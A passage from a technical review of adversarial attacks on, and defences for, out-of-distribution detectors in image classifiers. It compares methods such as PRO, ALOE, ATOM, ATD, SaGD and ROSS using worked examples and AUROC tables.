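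Enevoldsen and colleagues calculated this score for every objective they used in their attacks, in both directions and at several values of ε. The best version used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to lower the 2-norm of the logits, with an ε of 0.051. Its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.83 for plain MLS, which doesn't require a gradient or a second pass through the network. Since they picked the best of many versions, 0.81 may slightly overstate how well the score works.

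The reaction score adds little information beyond the MLS. When Enevoldsen and colleagues compared familiar and novel images with similar MLS values, the average reactions were almost the same. If a raccoon dog and a fox both had an MLS of 9, their scores would therefore typically fall by about the same amount. A second score would be most useful for such images, because the MLS can't separate them.

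The runner-up logit could explain this. If an attack lowers every image's top logit until another class's logit, at about 4, exceeds it, the drop is roughly the original MLS minus 4, so it ranks the images in nearly the same order as MLS does.

The reaction could still contain extra information despite the similar averages, because individual images vary around them. A detector that combined MLS with the reaction score would be a better test, but Enevoldsen and colleagues did not report one.

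### Do novel images lose confidence more easily?

Chen and colleagues found what looks like the opposite pattern. Their detector, PRO, takes K small steps that lower the familiarity score S and keeps the lowest value it meets:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left[\nabla_x S(x_{t-1})\right] \qquad S^*(x) = \min\{S(x_0), \ldots, S(x_K)\}$$

PRO subtracts the largest drop in an image's score from the original score, so it helps if scores drop further for novel images than for familiar ones. The reaction score relies on familiar images having the larger drop.

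#### The choice of score

Both patterns can occur in the same images, because Chen and colleagues measured drops in softmax scores and Enevoldsen and colleagues measured drops in the largest logit. Suppose an image of a fox has logits of 12, 4 and 2, and an attack lowers the first to 9. An image of a raccoon dog has logits of 5, 3.5 and 1, and the attack lowers the first to 4. The fox's MLS falls by 3 and the raccoon dog's by only 1, but the fox's MSP falls only from 0.9996 to 0.992, while the raccoon dog's falls from 0.81 to 0.60.

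This explanation may be incomplete. One of PRO's listed settings for CIFAR-10 uses a temperature of 1,000, at which the score changes almost in proportion to the logits. With CIFAR-100 as the novel set, the temperature-scaled version of PRO reached an AUROC of 0.889, while the energy score without perturbation reached 0.864. Small perturbations that lower the score may therefore help even when the score behaves much like a logit. Chen and colleagues did not report PRO results for MLS.

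#### The kind of novel image

The next table gives the AUROC on an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Novel images | MSP | ODIN | PRO with MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 0.889 | 0.836 | 0.900 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.915 | 0.846 | 0.924 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.889 | 0.851 | 0.897 |
| Textures | 0.899 | 0.869 | 0.891 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.910 |

In every row except textures, one method helps and the other hurts, though the two switch roles for handwritten digits. Whether familiar or novel images react more strongly therefore seems to depend partly on which novel images are used, although ODIN's temperature also affects its results.

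#### Step size

PRO takes tiny steps, typically three of 0.0003 for MSP on CIFAR-10, applied to pixel values that the network has already rescaled. If the rescaling standard deviation is about 0.25, no pixel changes by more than about 0.06 of a brightness level. The best reaction score used a change at least 57 times as large.

A tiny step measures how steeply the score falls, while a large one can also measure how far it falls before another class scores highest. Enevoldsen and colleagues found similar behaviour at all the step sizes they tried, but those may not have been as small as PRO's.

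#### Training and the number of classes

Chen and colleagues expected PRO to work better on networks trained to resist perturbations. If training keeps the average worst-case loss on familiar images below 𝓔, and the top class is the correct one, then the lowest MSP values of these images under perturbation average above e<sup>−𝓔</sup>. If 𝓔 is 0.2, this bound is about 0.82. The guarantee doesn't cover novel images because the network isn't trained on them.

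With generalised entropy, another softmax-based score, PRO modestly raised the AUROC against CIFAR-100, from 0.872 to 0.895 on the ordinary network and from 0.888 to 0.919 on a more robust one. Chen and colleagues describe the second network as adversarially trained, but they chose it for its resistance to common corruptions, so the guarantee may not apply to it. PRO also helped the ordinary network, so special training isn't necessary.

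PRO's advantage mostly disappeared on networks with more classes. Chen and colleagues report the error rate on one group of images when the threshold is set to classify 95% of the other group correctly. For novel images that resemble the familiar ones, PRO reduced this rate from 48.2% to 35.2% with the 10 classes of CIFAR-10. The rate rose from 54.8% to 56.1% with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and fell only from 65.7% to 65.0% with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The number of classes is unlikely to explain the conflict with Enevoldsen and colleagues' results, though, because their network had only 20 classes.

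The choice of score is the most convincing explanation because it allows both findings to be true of the same images. A researcher could check this by recording the changes in both MSP and MLS for the same TinyImageNet images, increasing the step size from one as small as PRO's to 0.051.

### Harmless changes instead of attacks

A defender can also test an image's reaction without computing a gradient. Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, light blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same, and 1 minus the average change in MSP. If five of the six changes leave the class at "fox" and the MSP moves by 0.1 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.9)/2, or about 0.87.

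They also proved a limit on what such a score can add. Let γ be the top logit's lead over the second, and Δ the list of changes in all the logits. The predicted class can change only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

To close a lead γ of 3, the logits must move a Euclidean distance of at least 2.12. The network's original output already contains γ, so consistency adds information only if the logits of two images with the same output tend to move differently.

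Kalita and Singh tested whether the size of the logit change under attack separates correct from wrong answers on familiar images. Among images with similar leads, the AUROC was 0.515, close to chance. Enevoldsen and colleagues found a similar result for images with equal MLS, although theirs concerns novelty instead of errors.

For novelty itself, Kalita and Singh used 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

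| Score | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Consistency, all six changes | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Consistency, noise only | 0.910 | 0.846 |
| Share of changes that keep the class | 0.684 | 0.725 |

The full consistency score did worse than MSP on both sets, even though it takes seven passes through the network and MSP takes one. Consistency under noise alone beat MSP on house numbers but not on CIFAR-100, which is closer to an open-set test. Kalita and Singh had not predicted the house-number result.

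Consistency was more useful for detecting attacked images. In the test with changes of up to 2/255, where MSP did worse than chance, the consistency score separated attacked images from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.83. The noise-only version, which had done best on house numbers, reached 0.58 and fell to 0.06 at 8/255.

### When the attacker knows about the test

Kalita and Singh then designed an attack both to change the predicted class and to keep the new prediction stable under the six changes. A weight λ set the importance of stability. They ran this attack on four of the networks.

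| Largest change | λ | Attacks that changed the class | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

At the highest weight, the attacked images were nearly always more stable than unaltered ones, but few of them still changed class. Kalita and Singh conclude that the attacker can rarely achieve both goals. The result at the middle weight is less reassuring, because at 8/255 the attacker kept 86% of the successes and still weakened the detector. Kalita and Singh tried only this one objective and warn that stronger attacks might do better.

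False familiarity probably doesn't involve this trade-off. To turn "fox" into "badger", the attacker has to push the image across the boundary between the two classes, and predictions are unstable near a boundary. A raccoon dog that the network already classifies as a badger doesn't have to cross a boundary. The attacker can increase the badger logit's lead, which raises the MSP and also makes the prediction harder to change. An attacker who wants false novelty can instead shrink the fox logit's lead on an image of a fox until mild changes flip the prediction.

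Nobody appears to have tested these attacks against a consistency score used for novelty. Enevoldsen and colleagues did not attack the reaction score, and Chen and colleagues did not attack PRO, but the way each score works suggests how an attack would turn out.

The reaction score could even help the attacker. Suppose an attack raises a raccoon dog's MLS from 5 to 11. The detector's downward step may undo most of that change, lowering the MLS by 5 or 6. The detector treats a large drop as a sign of familiarity, so the attack makes the raccoon dog look more like a fox.

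PRO should do better in principle, because it uses the score after the downward steps instead of the size of the drop. If those steps undid the attack, the raccoon dog's score would be low again. But an attack that changes pixels by two brightness levels is about 35 times as large as PRO's typical steps on CIFAR-10, so PRO would undo very little of it. For example, suppose the attack puts the badger logit 10 above the second-highest logit, and the other logits are negligible. If PRO reduces that lead to 9, the MSP only falls from 0.99995 to 0.99988. Larger steps might reverse more of the attack, but they can also raise the model's confidence on novel images.

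ODIN offers even less protection because its own perturbation step pushes the score in the direction the attacker wants. Sehwag and colleagues' targeted attack usually beat ODIN, and it provides the only direct evidence of how any of these detectors handles attacked images from outside the familiar classes.

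## Defences against both kinds of attack

ODIN and PRO perturb images only after training. A defender can also perturb images during training, so that the network learns to give an attacked fox photograph a high familiarity score and an attacked raccoon dog photograph a low one. Other defences calculate a limit on how far an attack can move a score, or combine the scores of several noisy copies of an image. A defence against false familiarity may not protect against false novelty, and either kind of defence may make the detector worse on unattacked images.

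### Adversarial training on familiar images

Ordinary adversarial training minimises the worst-case classification loss near each training image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{familiar}} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left[-\log p_y(x+\delta)\right]$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds the worst change δ, and training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to resist it. For a fox photograph, this should keep the probability of "fox" high and so make the maximum softmax probability (MSP) harder to lower. But the objective doesn't include novel images, so the training loss would stay the same even if a tiny change to a raccoon dog photograph greatly increased the fox logit.

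*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* tests adversarial training on familiar images alone against an attacker who changes both familiar and novel images by up to 1/255. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and six other image collections as novel, the attack lowered the AUROC of MSP from 0.916 to 0.103 on an ordinary network and from 0.872 to 0.667 on an adversarially trained one. The training therefore helped against this small attack but made detection worse on unattacked images. It also reduced classification accuracy from 94.1% to 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.3% to 70.6% on CIFAR-100.

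### Adding attacked outliers

The same paper's main method, ALOE, also trains on attacked outliers. These come from a large collection of web images, from which the researchers removed any that also appear in the CIFAR sets. ALOE adds a second term to the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left[-\log p_y(x+\delta)\right] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \log p_c(x+\delta)\right]$$

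The second loss is smallest when all K familiar classes have equal probability. With three classes, an outlier with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has a loss of 1.11, close to the minimum of 1.10. If the inner attack changes the probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the loss rises to 2.03, and training pushes the probabilities back towards equality. This attack makes an outlier look more like a familiar class, whereas the other inner attack makes the correct familiar class less probable.

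The trainer knows which images are outliers, so this is an informed attack. The papers on these defences report no uninformed attacks, but at a fixed threshold, an attacker who doesn't know which set an image comes from causes no more missed novelties or false alarms than one who does.

However, the first inner attack doesn't quite match a false novelty attack. It can succeed by making the model confidently classify a fox as a badger, which leaves the MSP high. The second term doesn't directly protect the maximum logit score (MLS) either, because probabilities can be equal without the logits being low.

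The next table compares ways of training the network, using MSP and the same attack on both groups.

| Training | AUROC, unattacked | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.916 | 0.103 |
| Ordinary, with unaltered outliers | 0.985 | 0.251 |
| Attacked familiar images only | 0.872 | 0.667 |
| Attacked familiar images and unaltered outliers | 0.978 | 0.784 |
| ALOE (both attacked) | 0.983 | 0.913 |

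ALOE barely reduces accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, classifying 93.9% of them correctly. But the attack is very small. At 4/255, ALOE's AUROC was 0.755, and on CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.837 to 0.612 even at 1/255. The attack targeted the class probabilities that MSP uses, so it tested the defence's own score. However, it altered known and novel images at once, so the results don't show whether ALOE protects better against false novelty or false familiarity.

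A second method from the same team, *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), attacks only the outliers. It gives the network an extra output for "novel" and trains it to use that output for attacked outliers. Before each pass through the training data, ATOM uses the current network to rank 400,000 outlier images from most to least familiar. For CIFAR-10, it skips the first 50,000, which may show familiar classes, and trains on the next 100,000.

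ATOM's method of choosing outliers and its adversarial training both matter. When the attacker altered only the novel images, ATOM's AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.889. Under the same attack, it fell to 0.686 with randomly chosen outliers and to 0.012 without adversarial training. ATOM also performed fairly well against a kind of attack it was not trained on, in which the attacker made 75 versions of each novel image with ordinary corruptions such as blur, then kept the one that looked most familiar. Its AUROC was 0.953 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.720 on CIFAR-100.

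These are all tests of false familiarity. ATOM is never trained on attacked familiar images, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could make familiar images look novel.

### Stronger attacks in each direction

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested detectors against attacks on familiar images (false novelty), novel images (false familiarity) and both. They used PGD on each detector's own score and allowed changes of up to 8/255. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and the novel ones from eight other datasets. The table gives the AUROC after each attack and includes their own defence, ATD.

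| Detector | Unattacked | False novelty | False familiarity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, MSP | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Training on attacked familiar images, MSP | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| Shao and colleagues' network, OpenMax | 0.827 | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| ALOE, MSP | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
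| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider attacks on one group more realistic, since altering both effectively doubles the attacker's budget.

The first two rows also suggest that false familiarity is the easier attack on some detectors other than MLS, but not all. It did more damage to MSP, while false novelty did more damage to the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis result fits the earlier two-feature example of a distance-based detector.

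ATOM was much weaker against false novelty attacks, which its training does not include. ALOE did better than ATOM against both kinds of attack, but its AUROC without an attack was only 0.843, compared with 0.983 in the original paper. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained it against changes of 8/255, so some of the drop may come from defending against a larger attack, though the test images also differed.

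Training on attacked familiar images gave almost the same AUROC against false novelty and false familiarity attacks, even though it used no novel images. One possible reason it didn't clearly favour familiar images is that the training attack is designed to produce a wrong class, while the test attack is designed to lower confidence.

A defence can look strong when it is tested with an attack on the wrong part of the system. With Shao and colleagues' denoising network, the detection AUROC was 0.813 under an attack on the predicted class, but 0.544 under an attack on the detector. The attack on the predicted class was still effective against the classifier, reducing its accuracy to 41.9%.

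#### The ATD defence

ATD trains a separate network, the discriminator D, to estimate the probability that an image is familiar. D receives features φ from a network that has already had adversarial training. A generator G learns to turn random numbers z into artificial features that D mistakes for those of familiar images. The full objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}} \log \min_\delta D(\varphi(x+\delta)) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}} \log\!\left(1-\max_\delta D(\varphi(x+\delta))\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_z \log\!\left(1-D(G(z))\right)$$

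Both inner attacks now target the score the system will use. They lower D for familiar images and raise it for real outliers, which are photographs of food. The generated features need no further attack, because G is already trained to make them look familiar.

AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, lowered ATD's AUROC only slightly more than PGD did, to 0.834 for false novelty and 0.861 for false familiarity. Attacks computed on other networks did less damage than attacks computed on ATD itself, as expected, though this pattern sometimes didn't hold for Shao and colleagues' defence. On TinyImageNet, changes of up to 4/255 lowered ATD's AUROC from 0.883 to 0.786 for false novelty and 0.781 for false familiarity.

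Most of the robustness came from the features. Without adversarial training of the discriminator, the AUROC was still 0.741 for false novelty and 0.720 for false familiarity. With features from an ordinary network, the values were 0.263 and 0.147.

### Can auxiliary outliers represent every novel class?

A camera system trained to reject food and web images may still accept a raccoon dog, and no training collection can include every animal that might walk past. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that ALOE works only when the training outliers closely resemble the novel images the system receives in use, which they say is usually not the case. In their tests of ALOE with MSP, the AUROC after a false familiarity attack varied widely between novel sets. It was 0.757 for one set of scenes, 0.476 for CIFAR-100 and 0.434 for photographs of household objects.

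#### Choosing better outliers

Chen and colleagues reply that the choice of outliers matters more than covering everything. For a simplified case in which the familiar data form a single round cloud in d dimensions, they prove that selected outliers reduce the number of familiar examples needed for a robust detector by a factor of γ², where γ describes the gap between familiar and novel data. If d is 10,000 and γ is d<sup>1/8</sup>, about 3.2, the detector needs roughly 100 examples instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

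The guarantee covers any novel data far enough from the cloud, including kinds absent from the outlier collection. But the proof assumes that some of the outliers surround the cloud on every side. Selecting the useful outliers can't satisfy this assumption if the collection has none on one side of the cloud.

Changing the collection can also make a large difference. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, replacing the web images with ImageNet ones reduced ATOM's acceptance rate for unattacked novel images from 32.3% to 15.5%.

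#### Generating outliers

ATD's generator also addresses this problem, since it can produce features that no real outlier in the training set has. *RODEO* describes a method that generates whole images instead. It uses text labels to guide a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, in turning familiar images into nearby outliers. A classifier then learns, under attack, to separate familiar images from these outliers.

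RODEO argues that training outliers should be varied and close to the familiar images, but still show something different. For the camera system, altering a fox image to show a similar but unfamiliar animal would be more useful than adding another photograph of soup. Generating images makes close outliers easier to obtain, but the operator still can't check that they cover the animals the camera will photograph.

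#### Training without outliers

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, train a network called SaGD without auxiliary outliers. Its two branches place images in different curved spaces. One groups each class tightly on a sphere, and the other uses a hyperbolic space, which suits hierarchical data. During training, they attack the familiar images and favour parameters that still work when changed slightly, because adversarial training can otherwise have difficulty reaching a good solution. The novelty score is an image's distance from one of its nearest training images.

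The published results are better than ATD's. The table gives the AUROC for attacks of up to 8/255 on both familiar and novel images.

| Familiar set | Defence | Unattacked | PGD | Mean of all six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ATD | 0.942 | 0.796 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-10 | SaGD | 0.958 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATD | 0.829 | 0.662 | 0.774 |
| CIFAR-100 | SaGD | 0.873 | 0.881 | 0.876 |

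The six conditions are unattacked images and five attacks. SaGD barely reduces AUROC on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, where the same two-branch network without the defence had an AUROC of 0.961.

SaGD's AUROC on CIFAR-100 was higher under PGD than without an attack, whereas an effective attack on the detector should lower it. The attacks came from a standard toolbox for attacking classifiers, and Li and colleagues describe no attack on the nearest-image distance that SaGD uses as its score. Stronger tests with AutoAttack have the same limitation, because AutoAttack normally targets the predicted class too. An attacker could instead pull a raccoon dog's features towards those of a stored fox photograph, or push a fox's features away from those of every stored photograph.

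The defence also depends heavily on the attack used in training. Li and colleagues chose one called Jitter, which rescales the logits and adds noise to the attack's objective. When they trained with PGD instead, the AUROC on unattacked CIFAR-10 images fell to 0.603. SaGD may be an advance, but these tests don't show how it would perform against false novelty or false familiarity attacks that target its own score.

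### Certified bounds

Even if one attack fails, a better one might succeed. A certified method addresses this by calculating limits on the score that hold for every change to the image within ε.

Interval bound propagation starts with the range of each pixel value and works out the lowest and highest possible output of each layer. Suppose a raccoon dog image has two pixel values, x<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 and x<sub>2</sub> = 0.3, and ε is 0.04. Two detectors feed the fox logit:

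$$h_1 = \max(0,\,10x_1 - 10x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,10x_2 - 5x_1) \qquad z_{\text{fox}} = h_1 + h_2$$

Without an attack, the detectors output 2 and 0.5, so the logit is 2.5. The first pixel value can range from 0.46 to 0.54 and the second from 0.26 to 0.34, so the detectors output at most 2.8 and 1.1, and the logit is at most 3.9. If the other logits have upper bounds below 3.9, no attack of this size can get the image past an MLS threshold of 5.

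The actual maximum is lower, at most 2.8, because the first detector peaks when x<sub>1</sub> is high and x<sub>2</sub> is low, while the second peaks in the reverse case. With a threshold of 3, the image would be safe but the method couldn't prove it. The gap between the calculated and actual maximums can grow from layer to layer, so researchers usually train networks to keep the bounds tight.

#### What the bound leaves open

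An upper bound on a novel image's score gives no protection against false novelty. If a fox scores 6 and its upper bound is 9, an attacker may still be able to lower its score below 5. Only a *lower* bound of at least 5 on the fox's score rules that out. A detector that gave every image a score of 0 would have perfect upper bounds for novel images, but it would also flag every fox as novel.

The difference also affects the AUROC. In the first section's example, three foxes score 9, 7 and 4, three raccoon dogs score 6, 3 and 2, and the AUROC is 0.89. If the raccoon dogs' upper bounds are 8, 4.5 and 3.5, the foxes still score higher in six of the nine pairs in the worst case, so no false familiarity attack within ε can push the AUROC below 0.67. If the foxes' lower bounds are 5, 2.5 and 1, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.33 for attacks on the foxes alone and 0.22 for attacks on both groups.

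With both bounds, an operator could also guard against attacks without knowing the set label. If an altered image of a raccoon dog scores above the threshold after an attack, its original is within ε of it and scored below the threshold, so the bounds calculated around the altered image must lie on both sides of the threshold. The same is true of an altered image of a fox whose score has fallen below the threshold. A system that sent all such images to a person would catch every successful attack within ε, but if the bounds were loose, it would also send many unaltered images.

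Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) developed GOOD, a certified detector. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier guarantees covered only regions around random noise, while GOOD's guarantees also cover images from other classification tasks. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that GOOD and a later method, ProoD, use bounds similar to interval bound propagation. They state, without giving figures, that certified defences still can't compete with adversarial training against perturbations of 8/255.

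### Smoothing the score

Smoothing adds random noise to an image many times and combines the resulting scores. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, use it in a detector called ROSS, which works with an already trained network. ROSS makes 25 noisy copies, takes the median of their scores, and measures how widely the scores vary around it. That variation, σ<sub>med</sub>, is the median absolute deviation. The final score is

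$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

95% of familiar images score above the cut-off S<sub>95</sub>. Images above the cut-off get a bonus, which is larger when their scores vary less. Suppose S<sub>95</sub> is 0.8, λ is 0.05, and a fox and a raccoon dog both have a median score of 0.9. If the fox's variation is 0.01 and the raccoon dog's is 0.05, the fox's final score is 1.4 and the raccoon dog's is 1.0.

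The bonus can't move an image across S<sub>95</sub>, so an operator who uses S<sub>95</sub> as the threshold gets the same decisions from the median alone. Novel images also aren't always less stable. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, stability alone had an AUROC of 0.344, worse than chance, and ROSS was no better than the median on unattacked images.

The next table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 under attacks in each direction. GEN is the generalised entropy score.

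| Detector | False novelty, 4/255 | False familiarity, 4/255 | False novelty, 8/255 | False familiarity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.512 | 0.229 | 0.208 | 0.032 |
| GEN | 0.524 | 0.241 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| PRO with GEN | 0.719 | 0.413 | 0.560 | 0.105 |
| ROSS with energy | 0.715 | 0.700 | 0.570 | 0.512 |
| ROSS with GEN | 0.720 | 0.716 | 0.569 | 0.543 |

ROSS protects about equally against false novelty and false familiarity attacks, while PRO helps more against false novelty. PRO still gives some protection against false familiarity, though these attacks did not account for its downward steps.

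The energy score is closely related to MLS, and false familiarity again did more damage than false novelty in the first row, which supports Enevoldsen and colleagues' informed results with another dataset and network. But on CIFAR-100 at 4/255, false novelty did slightly more damage, with an energy score AUROC of 0.205 compared with 0.227 for false familiarity.

The protection makes detection worse on unattacked images. On CIFAR-10, ROSS with GEN had an AUROC of 0.847 at the standard noise level of 0.1, compared with 0.912 at a noise level of 0.025. The lower noise level gave much less protection, with an AUROC of 0.189 under false familiarity attacks of 8/255. Scoring the copies adds little time because a graphics processor can score them together. In one test, the time per image rose from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

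Smoothing can produce certified bounds, but Stoica and colleagues don't provide any. For a median over unlimited Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a change of Euclidean size r keeps the new median between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the original noisy scores. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a σ of 0.1, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 1/255 gives an r of about 0.22 and bounds at roughly the 1.5th and 98.5th percentiles. Changing them by 8/255 gives an r of 1.74, and the bounds then include practically every possible score.

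The attacks in the table targeted the original scores, not ROSS. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS directly, using gradients averaged over the noise, with five noisy copies and changes of up to 4/255. This left the AUROC about 3 percentage points higher than attacking the original scores did. They argue that the original score gives a clearer gradient at this noise level. But an attacker who knows about ROSS can always use the simpler attack, so the weaker result suggests that the direct attack was poorly optimised. A stronger direct attack might lower the AUROC below the figures in the table.
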